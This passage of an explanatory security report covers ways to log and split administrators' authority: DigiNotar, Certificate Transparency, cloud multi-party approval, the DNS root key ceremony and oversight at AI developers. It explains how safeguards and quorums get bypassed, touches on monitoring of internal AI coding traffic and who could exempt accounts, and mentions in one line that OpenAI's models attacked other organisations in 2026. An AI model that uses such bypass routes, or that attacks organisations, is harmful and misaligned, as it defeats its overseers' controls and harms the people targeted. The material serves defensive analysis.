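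Fox-IT could make this count because many browsers sent DigiNotar a query to check whether a certificate was still valid, and DigiNotar logged the queries. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) reports that the normal answer for a certificate missing from DigiNotar's records was "good". From September 1, DigiNotar answered "revoked" for any such certificate.

DigiNotar had several safeguards around its signing keys.

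| Safeguard | How the intruder got past it |
|---|---|
| Locked server room with a hand scanner, a PIN and interlocking doors | Logged in to the servers over the network |
| 24 network segments, with the certificate servers closed to the internet | Went through other captured machines |
| Approval of each request by two people | Sent requests directly to the signing software |
| Private keys in a hardware security module, activated by smartcard | Used keys that were already active |
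| Logs on the certificate servers | Had administrator rights there and deleted records |

A cascade of failures gave access to the servers, but the remaining safeguards then had a common-mode failure. Prins found that all the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and weak password opened all of them. The approval rule and the logs relied on the servers that this login controlled.

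DigiNotar ran a separate certificate authority for card payments in shops, and it told Fox-IT that the smartcard for that authority had stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. The intruder had captured this authority's server too, but could not have signed anything with an inactive key. Fox-IT therefore made an exception for this authority's certificates when it concluded that nobody could trust the rest. The smartcard worked as a safeguard because an intruder with the domain administrator's password still could not take it out of the vault. Records of when the other smartcards were in use might have cleared more of DigiNotar's authorities, but the company had none.

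Unreliable logs made the damage much worse. Investigators could use a suspicious entry as a clue but could conclude nothing from the absence of one. The logs also omitted serial numbers, which DigiNotar needed to revoke certificates. For 198 of the 531 false certificates, investigators found a log entry but neither the certificate nor its serial number. The serial number of the Google certificate used in Iran survived only in a deleted database file that investigators recovered.

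DigiNotar noticed the intrusion itself. On July 19 it repaired a broken daily test that compared its issued certificates with its office records, and found that the two did not match. It revoked the false certificates it could find, and by the end of the month it believed it had contained the problem. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists DigiNotar's failure to report the attack immediately as the first of three major issues.

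The public found out because a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google forum on August 28 that his browser had shown a warning. He was using Chrome, which made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. Google could build that check because it made both the browser and the websites, which most site owners did not. The Dutch government and most browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and a court declared the company bankrupt on September 20.

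### Making every certificate public

Certificate Transparency began in 2013 in response to DigiNotar and other failures of certificate authorities. Certificate Transparency, the project's website, describes how it works:

1. A website's owner requests a certificate, and the authority checks that the applicant controls the address.
2. The authority creates a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. It sends the precertificate to several public logs.
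3. Each log immediately returns a signed promise to include the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours.
4. The authority attaches the promises to the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the owner.
5. Each log adds its new entries and signs a new summary of its entire contents.
6. When somebody visits the site, the browser checks the promises as well as the authority's signature.
7. Programs called monitors read the logs and alert owners when a certificate for their address appears.

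At step 3, a log returns a promise to add the entry rather than proof that it has already done so, which keeps a busy or faulty log from delaying new certificates. The project calls this promise a signed certificate timestamp.

Public logs do not prevent an authority from signing a false certificate. But the main browsers reject certificates that are not logged, so an intruder who wants those browsers to accept a false one has to log it where the domain's owner can find it. The owner is the right person to look because only she knows which certificates she requested.

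If DigiNotar's certificates had needed such promises, the false Google certificate of July 10 should have been public by July 11. Heavy use of it in Iran began on August 4, so Google would have had more than three weeks to find it and warn browser makers. An intruder who expected this might have used the certificate at once, but would then have been able to eavesdrop for a few days instead of a few weeks.

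### How a log proves what it contains

A public transparency log uses a hash tree to show that nobody has removed or changed an entry. A hash is a fingerprint of a piece of data, here 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

A log with eight certificates, A to H, hashes each certificate and then combines the hashes in pairs, making AB, CD, EF and GH. It combines those into ABCD and EFGH, then combines these two into a single root hash, which it signs. The root depends on every entry below it, as MDN's *Certificate Transparency* explains.

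To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes D, AB and EFGH. The checker hashes C and combines the result in turn with D to get CD, with AB to get ABCD, and with EFGH to get the root. If this matches the signed root, C is in the log.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Thirty doublings of a single entry make about a billion entries, so a proof in a log that size takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. A list of all the entries' hashes would take about 34 gigabytes. In mid-2026, Certificate Transparency reported that about 2.56 billion certificates had been logged since 2013. If one log held them all, a proof would need at most 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes.

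The same tree lets a monitor check whether the operator has changed old entries. Suppose the log held only entries A to D yesterday, and a monitor kept that day's root, ABCD. Today the operator supplies EFGH, and the monitor combines the two. If the result matches today's signed root, all of yesterday's entries are still there, unchanged. Anyone who kept an old root can run this check, whereas write-once storage relies on the storage provider to enforce the lock.

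A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to browsers and the other to monitors, but anyone who compared their roots would see that they differed. The operator could also sign a promise to add a certificate and never add it. Under the technical specification, IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, anyone who has seen the promise can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and failure to supply that proof is evidence against the operator.

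### How many companies would have to collude?

Before Certificate Transparency, any one certificate authority was enough for an intruder to impersonate a website. Hardenize, a web security company, pointed out that an intruder who wants a secret certificate that Chrome will accept now needs an authority to issue it and two log operators to sign promises to publish it that they don't keep. If the authority also runs one of the logs, as several large authorities do, two companies are enough. Hardenize added that one government might be able to compel all of them if they were in the same country, and that most logs ran the same software, so one flaw could let an intruder into several.

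Google's first solution was to have Chrome require at least one promise from a log that Google ran, which gave Google its own copy of every certificate. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*, explains that there were few other operators at the time. In March 2021 Chrome began auditing whether logs had kept their promises. O'Brien (2022), in *Chrome CT Policy Update*, then announced that certificates issued from April 15, 2022 would no longer need a promise from a Google log, but would need promises from two distinct operators.

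Control over Certificate Transparency logs is spread more widely than control over the rules that govern them. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires operators to apply before Chrome will recognise their logs, and Google can change the policy. Google also runs logs and its own certificate authority. A few browser makers therefore hold ultimate authority over the whole system, though they make their decisions about certificate authorities in public and often explain them at length.

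### What the logs have led to

The logs let browser makers and website owners check whether authorities follow their stated practices, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency*. Two large authorities have lost browsers' trust partly as a result.

In 2015 Google noticed a logged certificate for its own address that an authority owned by Symantec had issued without Google's request. Symantec said its staff had been testing, but further searches found many more test certificates, including over 2,000 for addresses that nobody had registered. Google required Symantec to log every new certificate starting in 2016. After outsiders found more faults in 2017, browser makers phased out trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

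Entrust lost Chrome's trust in 2024 without any known intrusion, mainly because it issued certificates that broke technical rules and was slow to revoke them. Google announced in June that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates that autumn. Chrome used the date in the logs' promises to decide which certificates were new, so Entrust could not have evaded the cutoff by backdating certificates.

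The logs supplied much of the evidence in both cases, but browser makers imposed the penalty. An authority cannot sell certificates that browsers reject. A log of administrators' actions would have much less effect if nobody had the power to punish the misconduct it revealed.

### Certificates for 1.1.1.1

Publication failed to alert Cloudflare quickly to unauthorized certificates that came to light in September 2025. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates without permission between February 2024 and August 2025 for 1.1.1.1, the internet address of Cloudflare's free DNS service. Fina said the certificates were for internal tests and that someone had entered the wrong address.

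The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders more than 18 months after the first one. Cloudflare runs both a log and a monitoring service that alerts customers to this problem, and it admitted it had "failed three times". First, its monitor did not send alerts for certificates that name an internet address instead of a web name. Second, Cloudflare issues too many certificates for its staff to review by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Third, because of the noise, it had left alerts off for some of its own domains.

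Cloudflare staff then misjudged two reports sent on September 2 and 3 through the company's programme for security researchers. They responded to a third warning, on a public mailing list. Cloudflare notified Microsoft, whose root store included Fina, and Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours later. By then Fina had revoked nine of the twelve, including five within about half an hour of issuing them.

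Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate it, though it could not rule that out. Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not trust Fina by default, so the certificates mainly exposed Windows users. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, argued that Fina gave Windows users in general too little benefit to deserve a place in Microsoft's root store. Each authority in the store adds risk for everyone who relies on it, so a small authority whose customers are mostly in one country is hard to justify.

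Finding the certificates was also partly luck. Most programs that use encrypted DNS do not require proof of logging, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs and the programs that trusted it would still have accepted them. Cloudflare has said it is working to extend the requirement to programs that use encrypted DNS.

### When a log breaks

The logs themselves can also fail. In 2020 an intruder exploited a flaw in a server management tool and exposed the signing key of one of DigiCert's logs. DigiCert's other logs ran on separate systems and were unaffected. The following year, a single wrong bit in an entry of another DigiCert log meant that the log's contents did not match its signed root. DigiCert could have corrected the error in an ordinary database, but published entries in an append-only log cannot be changed, so it stopped adding to the log.

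Websites kept working through both failures because their certificates carried promises from other logs. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* requires at least one promise from a log that is still in good standing when the browser checks, but the others may come from logs that have since retired.

Logs also change operators. When DigiCert bought Symantec's certificate business in 2017, it took over Symantec's logs, so two operators became one. The format of Chrome's log list can record a log's previous operators and the dates they stopped running it. Without that record, a sale could make an old certificate's promises from two independent operators look as if they came from one company. Other logs have closed because they cost too much to run. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, announced in 2025 that it would shut its older logs and replace them with logs of a cheaper design.

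Firefox's desktop version began requiring certificates to be logged in February 2025, joining Chrome and Safari. In April 2025 the industry's standards body voted to shorten the maximum life of certificates to 200 days from March 2026, 100 from March 2027 and 47 from March 2029, according to Unmitigated Risk. Fina's certificates were each valid for a year, whereas under the 47-day limit a false certificate that nobody notices will expire much sooner. But a site that renews only at the limit will need about eight certificates a year, so logs will have to handle many more entries and owners will have more alerts to sort through.

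### Could a company log its administrators this way?

Like a certificate, an administrator's grant of access is a statement that other systems accept, so a company could in principle publish it too. Three conditions would have to hold.

Some system outside the administrator's control has to refuse acts that are not in the log. In the invented AI company, the store that holds the model's weights could accept a new custodian only if the change arrived with promises from two logs to record it. If an administrator exempted himself from logging, his changes would then have no effect. Write-once storage can't block unlogged changes in this way. The same rule would help with forged login tokens, which no public log records today. An intruder with a stolen signing key would have to publish each forgery or have it refused. Logins would be harder to log publicly, however, because they are far more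 numerous than certificates and much more private.

On the web, browser makers control the check, and certificate authorities can't switch it off. This separation would be harder to arrange in a company, because the identity administrator can often change the settings of the system that does the checking. An administrator who can do that can get around the rule, so it restricts only people with less power.

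Several operators also have to run the logs, with separate staff and with logins that do not go through the company's identity provider.

Finally, someone who knows which acts are genuine has to watch for false ones. A release reviewer can tell whether he gave an approval listed under his name, just as FireEye's employee knew he had not registered a second phone. Alerts have to reach the reviewer by a route the administrator can't redirect. The monitoring should take less work than Cloudflare's, because a company may add a custodian only a few times a year, but Cloudflare's experience is a good reason to test that the alerts arrive.

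Even then, late discovery helps less than it does with certificates. Browser makers can block a false certificate at any time, but nobody can recall a copied model. Publication therefore suits acts that take time to exploit or that somebody can reverse, such as adding an identity provider or shortening how long a log keeps its records. For more dangerous acts, the company could add a delay, so that a new custodian's access begins a day after the entry appears. The delay would be inconvenient when a custodian falls ill and the company needs a replacement the same day.

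### Public logs of software signatures

Sigstore, a free service for open-source software, applies the idea outside the web. A developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts ten minutes. The developer signs the release with it, and a public log records the signature. Tools that verify Sigstore signatures can reject a release that has no log entry.

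Sigstore still depends on the identity provider, because an intruder who takes over the developer's login can sign a malicious release. But the signature appears in a public log under the developer's name, where she can find it. Sigstore meets the other conditions less well than the web does, because many programs install software without checking the log and most public users rely on one organisation's log.

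A log of signatures alone would not have exposed the tampered SolarWinds update, because its entry would have looked like the entry for any other release. Someone would also have had to rebuild the program from the source code and notice that the result was different.

The main objection to these logs is privacy. Certificate logs show the address of every site that requests a publicly trusted certificate, which can reveal an unannounced product or the name of an internal system, and attackers read the logs to find new targets. Sigstore's log can permanently display a developer's email address. A public record of administrators' actions would be worse, because it would show an intruder which accounts are privileged, who has just joined and when people usually work.

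A company can reduce this, as with an outside copy of its logs, by publishing only the hash of each action and giving the details to the people concerned and to an auditor. There are few enough plausible actions ("Anna added Ben to the weights custodians") that an outsider could hash them all and look for a match, so the company has to add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Only the people with the details could judge whether an action was improper, so at least one of them would have to be independent of the administrator for the protection to work.

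## How can authority be split so that no one role controls every layer?

Publishing an administrator's actions helps other people notice misuse, usually after it has happened. Splitting the administrator's authority can prevent some misuse, because an attacker would then have to compromise more than one person. But each method of splitting divides only some of an administrator's powers. A company can share the power to grant access among four people and still leave one help desk able to recover all four accounts.

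### Separate administrators and a second identity provider

The simplest method is to give each safeguard its own administrator, whose account has no rights over the other safeguards. At the hypothetical AI company, one person would manage the weights custodians, another the release reviewers, a third the log, and a fourth the shutdown control. This divides the power to configure safeguards and grant access among the four administrators.

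Suppose an intruder has a 1 in 200 chance of compromising each administrator. If four administrators each control one safeguard, instead of one administrator controlling all four, the chance of losing at least one safeguard rises from 0.5% to about 2%. The chance of losing all four falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1.6 billion if the compromises are independent. They wouldn't be, since the same intruder would be targeting all four people. Even so, the company has accepted more frequent small losses in exchange for making a total loss much rarer.

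Splitting authority among four administrators does not split control of account recovery if they all log in through one identity provider, because whoever can reset one of their logins can probably reset the rest. The company can move the few most sensitive roles to a second provider with its own administrators and its own procedure for lost logins. An intruder then has to compromise both providers to defeat every safeguard.

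Administrators can easily connect the second provider back to the first by accident. If the second provider copies its users and groups from the main staff directory, an administrator of that directory can still appoint a weights custodian. Emailed password resets can also link the two, as they can with a second cloud provider. CERT NZ recommends reviewing once a year which systems are connected to the central provider, which could also catch a safeguard that somebody had moved back for convenience.

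### Two of three approvers

Quorum approval lets administrators keep their powers but requires other people's consent for certain actions. Suppose an action needs 2 of 3 approvers, and an intruder has a 1 in 100 chance of capturing each approver, independently. The chance of capturing exactly two is 3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000297, and the chance of capturing all three is 0.000001. The intruder's chance of capturing enough approvers is therefore 0.000298, or about 3 in 10,000.

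If each approver is also unavailable 1 time in 20, then by the same method at least two are unavailable 0.7% of the time, and the action has to wait. A single approver would be captured 1 time in 100 and unavailable 5% of the time, so the 2-of-3 rule is better on both counts.

If one administrator can reset all three approvers' logins, and an intruder captures that administrator's account 1 time in 200, the total risk becomes 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.000298, or about 1 in 190. Nearly all of that risk comes from the administrator.

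| Rule | Intruder obtains approval | Absences block approval | Intruder obtains approval if one administrator can reset every login |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 approver | 1 in 100 | 5% | About 1 in 67 |
| 2 of 3 | About 3 in 10,000 | 0.7% | About 1 in 190 |
| 3 of 5 | About 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | About 1 in 200 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 14% | About 1 in 200 |

Requiring 3 of 5 approvers instead of 2 of 3 cuts the risk thirtyfold when nobody can reset the approvers' logins, but by only about 5% when one administrator can. A company that only adds approvers may therefore gain almost nothing.

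The main test of any split is who can get around it. Someone could do so by replacing the approvers with people they choose, resetting the approvers' logins and voting as them, lowering the approval threshold to one, or restoring from backup. The last is less obvious, but a person who can restore an old copy of the weights into an account with no approval rule does not need the approvers, and restoring settings from before the rule existed could remove it.

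### Approval rules at Amazon, Microsoft and Google

On March 11, 2026, a cyberattack on the US medical technology company Stryker affected its Microsoft systems. A week later, CISA (2026) warned that attackers were misusing the software companies use to manage their staff's computers and phones. It urged companies to require a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions such as wiping devices.

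Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes how Intune, its device management service, can require a second administrator's approval for device wipes, scripts, applications, and changes to roles or to the approval policies themselves. No administrator, not even a Global Administrator, can approve their own request. But like the invented company's deployment gate, the rule compares accounts rather than people, so a person with two suitable accounts could satisfy it alone.

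Anyone who can edit Intune's approver group can appoint an approver, so a company should find out who can edit it before relying on the approval rule. Microsoft warns that a policy protecting changes to roles can cause a deadlock by blocking the role assignment that approvers need before they can approve anything. Its instructions for fixing this are to delete the policy, and they don't mention a second approval for the deletion, so a company should test whether one administrator can do it alone.

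Google offers multi-party approvals in Workspace, its email and office service. Google's *Multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2024) announced a first list of protected settings that included account recovery, second factors and session control. These were a sensible place to start because they affect who can log in as whom. Google (2025) later added exports from Vault, its tool for searching stored messages and files. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* also lists settings for groups and domains.

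Google's multi-party approval feature is off by default and requires the customer to have at least two super administrators, who hold the highest role, according to *More granular controls for multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2025). An approver must also have permission to perform the action. Google intends this rule to exclude people with inadequate permissions, and it probably means that approvers understand what they are approving. But it also limits approvers to powerful administrators, who are likely to work in one department and report to one manager.

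Amazon's version is closer to a true quorum. AWS's *Create an approval team* requires at least three approvers and a threshold of at least two, and recommends a threshold below the full number so one absence doesn't block approval. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, an approved action runs with the requester's permissions, so approvers don't need those permissions and could come from the legal or finance department. Changing an active team's members or threshold, or deleting the team, requires the team's own approval. This covers two of the four powers, replacing approvers and changing the threshold. An approval team can also protect a separate backup vault, which is relevant to restoring from backup.

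AWS approvers log in through IAM Identity Center, which also manages staff access to a customer's AWS accounts. An administrator of that service could reset an approver's credentials and then vote as the approver. In February 2026, AWS closed this route by emailing a six-digit code to the approver, who must enter it within 10 minutes for the vote to count (AWS, 2026).

The protection the code adds depends on who controls the approver's email. If the company's email runs on a different system with different administrators, an intruder has to compromise both that system and the login system. If one person can reset the approver's login and also open the approver's email, the code adds little. Amazon's announcement also doesn't specify whether an administrator could first change the address that receives the code.

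All three companies enforce these rules in software they run, so each provider still has authority over the quorum, as it does over a customer's other safeguards.

### Splitting a key

Threshold secret sharing splits a key among n people so that any k of them can reconstruct it and fewer than k can learn nothing about it. The k-person requirement therefore does not depend on software to count votes.

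The 2 of 3 version uses a straight line. If the secret is 7, whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. The three holders receive the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find the secret where it crosses the vertical axis, at 7. One holder alone can draw a line from their point to any height on the axis, so they can't tell which height is the secret. Real schemes use huge numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, so that a single share gives no hint at all. A 5 of 7 scheme uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

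No administrator can lower this threshold with a setting, because the complete key does not exist anywhere until enough holders meet. The key is vulnerable when it is split, because whoever creates the shares sees all of it and could keep a copy, and again when the holders reassemble it. A hardware security module protects the key at both points if it generates the key internally, accepts the shares or the holders' cards, and never releases the key in readable form.

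A hardware security module can require a quorum to approve each use of a key. DigiNotar's two-person approval rule failed because it was enforced outside the modules, whose keys were already active. Requiring several people to be physically present for each use would have made the modules much harder to misuse over the network.

### The signing ceremony for the domain-name root

The top level of the domain-name system (DNS), called the root, directs queries to .org, .com and the rest. Many names now have signatures that let a computer check that an answer is genuine. Each level authenticates the one below it, and the chain starts from a single signing key for the root. Anyone who could use that key and intercept a victim's traffic could forge answers for any name in the chain.

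An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, operates this key and publishes its rules under the name IANA. Another company, Verisign, operates a second key that signs the root's contents from day to day, according to its practice statement (Verisign, 2024). The top key is mainly used to sign Verisign's keys for the next quarter, in a ceremony that runs roughly as follows.

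1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys it wants signed, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.
2. Staff enter one of two secure facilities. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025), the ceremony administrator may enter the two inner tiers only with an internal witness, and the safe controllers need an escort at all times.
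3. At least three of seven crypto officers, who are outside volunteers, use their cards to activate the hardware module, inserting them one at a time.
4. The participants check that the file's fingerprint matches the one Verisign supplied, and the module signs.
5. Staff shut the module down and put the equipment back in sealed, numbered bags.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers to come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, and enough of them must stay for as long as the module is active. All the officers' cards have the same PIN, which IANA publishes in the policy, so the protection comes from the cards. These are kept in safe deposit boxes inside the facility, and the officers keep the keys to the boxes.

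Recovering the signing key requires a separate quorum. The facilities hold encrypted backups of the key, and another seven outside volunteers hold shares of the key that decrypts them. Five of the seven must cooperate to decrypt a backup, so a thief would need their shares as well as a backup from a guarded building. Each volunteer must prove once a year that they still have their share, and no person or organisation may ever hold the whole decryption key.

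### When the quorum could not meet

In February 2020 a faulty safe lock delayed the Root Key Signing Key ceremony. IANA announced the postponement on February 12 (*Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). Davies (2020), who ran the operation, told a mailing list that it took until February 15 to open the safe.

Pandemic travel restrictions affected all seven officers at once, which is a common-mode failure of people instead of safeguards. If each officer were absent 1 time in 20 independently, five would be missing together about 6 times in a million. One option was to use the officers' credentials without them present, by having their keys sent ahead or drilling open the deposit boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement.

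ICANN held a reduced ceremony on April 23. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020), the representatives transferred what they held to different members of ICANN's staff, so that no single employee had everything. Only seven people attended in person, the representatives took part remotely, and ICANN streamed the event. ICANN also signed nine months of material instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

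The staff can therefore bypass the officers, and the written rules allow it. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), if the officers cannot come and the signatures are about to expire, staff film the event and drill the boxes. IANA (2020) noted that staff had already drilled the boxes of two representatives who resigned.

Myasoedov's objection is serious, since a quorum that staff can bypass in an emergency is weaker than its rules suggest. But drilling a deposit box takes several people inside a monitored building and leaves damage that anyone who later opens the safe will see, whereas one person can reset a password in a few seconds without changing any membership list.

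### Ending the regress

If a company names someone who can replace the approvers, the same question arises about who can replace that person. If the company appoints a second quorum to guard the first and a third to guard the second, it still has to decide who can replace the members of the third.

Amazon has the approval team approve changes to itself, so no second group is needed to oversee it. This keeps outsiders from altering the team. But if changes need approval from two of the team's three members, two compromised members can add anyone they like, and if two members leave the company at once, the remaining one can't approve their replacements.

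The root's operator relies on three protections that an administrator cannot change from a keyboard. Physical custody requires somebody to be in the building with the right card. The officers come from separate organisations, so no single employer can order enough of them to cooperate. The public can also watch the ceremonies. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the archived broadcast, the script, footage from three cameras and the signing logs for the ceremony of August 12, 2026.

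| Who can... | Amazon approval team | Domain-name root |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the approvers? | The team, by its usual threshold | The operator, but only with people from outside |
| Reset their logins? | Administrators of the login service, who also need the emailed code | Nobody remotely; staff can drill the boxes |
| Change the threshold? | The team | A policy committee, in public rules |
| Restore from backup? | Depends on how the customer protects its backups | Five of seven outsiders, with backups from the facility |

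Outsiders also limit what the root's operator can do without its quorum. In a disaster, its staff may create a temporary key elsewhere and publish it as the new root key. But computers around the world check signatures against the key they already have, and would reject the new one until their operators accepted it. ICANN (2026) announced in May that it planned to replace the key on October 11, which would be only the second replacement ever. Few computers would accept a new root key that a thief made in secret.

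Most companies could not ask strangers to guard their systems, but they can use parts of this arrangement. A company might keep a hardware key for the gate in its lawyers' safe, or give an outside auditor one of three votes on changes to the log. The company pays both the lawyers and the auditor, and either could give in to pressure, but one administrator would find it harder to impersonate them than a colleague in the same directory.

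### What splitting costs

Splitting authority slows work down. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* lists delay among the risks but does not quantify it. Amazon's approval requests expire after 24 hours, and Amazon treats an unanswered request as rejected. Intune requests expire after three days. Intune sends no notification when a request arrives, so an administrator in a hurry has to contact an approver another way. Once the request is approved, the administrator must return to complete the change.

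The root ceremony takes more time and effort by comparison. The August 2026 ceremony was scheduled for four hours, with another day in reserve. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each officer travels to one or two ceremonies a year and provides documents for a background check every five years. That is reasonable for a key that is needed four times a year. A company that releases software every day could not work this way and would have to save the strictest methods for rare actions, such as changing who may copy the weights.

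Splitting authority also creates more accounts to secure, each with a login that can be stolen and a hardware key that can be lost. A small company may not have four people with the right skills. If it gave one engineer all four accounts, the roles would be separate on paper, but that person could still disable every safeguard.

The drawback that worries people most is that approvers may approve requests without reading them. If approvers are careless, an intruder who captures an ordinary requester's account doesn't need to capture any of theirs. Suppose each of three approvers lets through one bad request in ten. At least two will approve the same bad request about 2.8% of the time. If the intruder captures the requester 1 time in 100, this route succeeds about 3 times in 10,000. That is about as often as capturing two approvers succeeds, so the total risk roughly doubles. If each approver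 lets through one bad request in three, this route is about nine times as likely to succeed as capturing two approvers.

Carelessness is unlikely to be independent either, because all three approvers are busy in the same week and each may assume that the others have checked. The guides from Microsoft and Amazon give no figures for how often this happens, how long approvals take, or how much a second set of accounts costs to run. The 1 in 10 here is a guess, like the other inputs.

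A company could measure how often its own approvers fail. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) introduced test votes that find approvers who don't answer, and Amazon recommends running one every 90 days. Careless approvers would still pass, because the test doesn't catch somebody who approves everything. An occasional request that any attentive reader should reject would catch them, provided that approving it does no harm.

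## Where do AI developers' safeguards depend on the same people and systems?

AI developers could use any of these methods to split authority over their models, and OpenAI lists multi-party approval among its controls. But a quorum fails if one administrator can bypass it, and outsiders know very little about who the administrators are at any leading developer. Most of the public evidence comes from the developers' own documents, and some comes from employees, court filings and researchers who broke in.

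### What developers state and what outsiders have checked

Many developers publish a safety framework that lists the dangers they test for and the safeguards they promise. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI states that it protects unreleased model weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor login, multi-party approval and detailed logs. It also cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor tests over several months whether a company's controls work as described. The auditor could confirm that two people approve each request for the weights without checking whether one administrator can reset both of their logins.

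According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to securing model weights against insiders, while others have made no public commitments on security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft and points to a 2024 recommendation from the research institute RAND to reduce the number of people with access. This helps against a dishonest person who has been given access, but it doesn't constrain an administrator who can grant access to others.

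In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) drew on the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other public documents and the relevant laws to describe a generic developer, then looked for who was supposed to take each action. They found no named owner for four actions: keeping the access policy up to date, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting a model. They could identify the technical controls that enforce access rules, but not who writes the rules.

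They also found a named role that can put a model into temporary use before an audit finishes, but no role responsible for withdrawing it. The researchers caution that companies may have assigned all these tasks without disclosing it, and that other analysts might read the same documents differently. The gaps are therefore evidence of what companies publish, but only weak evidence of how they work.

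*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' frameworks against a long list of criteria. The median score was 18%. On risk governance, which covers who is responsible for what, the median was 20%, although a developer that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 75%. The same caution applies to these scores, because a developer with good controls but a vague framework would score badly.

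The companies give more detail about monitoring. OpenAI says that a powerful model reviews about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of roughly 30 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). At Anthropic, automated filters do most of the monitoring, and people read about thirty summaries a week. These figures describe how much the monitors see, but not who could exempt an account from monitoring.

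Release decisions have the clearest chain of authority. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation. Only a committee of the board oversees the leaders, so they are by design the root of authority for a release, as they would be in most companies.

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Two employees had emailed executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but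 the reporters saw the messages. If the account is right, the same small group weighed security against the release schedule, and separate technical controls would not have changed its decision.

### Three changes to Grok's instructions

A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour without altering its weights by editing the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before each conversation. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows three ways this can happen.

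In February 2025 Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the instruction to Grok's prompt without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users noticed because they could read the prompt, and xAI then reversed the change.

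On May 14, 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt again, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that somebody had bypassed its review process, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company promised more checks, a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publication of its prompts on GitHub. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) carried the same statement. Both reports rely on xAI's account, and VentureBeat noted that the company had given no names or technical details. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the person found a gap in the review process or had the power to switch it off.

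The third change, in July 2025, did not require a breach. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI itself had changed the instructions so that Grok would assume viewpoints from the media were biased. Stricter review would stop an employee acting alone, but the company's leaders can usually decide what the reviewers approve.

Publishing the prompts makes all three kinds of change easier to spot, much as public logs expose false certificates. But the protection is weaker than on the web, where browsers reject certificates that nobody has logged, because Grok's users have no comparable way to confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

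| Safeguard | Developer's own statement | Evidence from outside | Open question about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | OpenAI requires multi-party approval and logging | Auditors have evaluated OpenAI's security controls | Who can reset the approvers' logins? |
| Monitoring of internal use | OpenAI monitors nearly all internal coding traffic | Employees warned of poor monitoring during tests | Who can exempt an account? |
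| Release decisions | OpenAI's leaders decide and a board committee oversees them | Employees say the schedule took priority over their warnings | Can leaders release a model before the board knows? |
| Model's instructions | xAI reviews changes and publishes prompts | Users found one unapproved change | Does the published prompt match the one in use? |

OpenAI takes up much of the table because it has faced the most scrutiny since its models attacked other organisations in 2026. Its rivals may not separate authority any better.

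### Broad access to OpenAI's code

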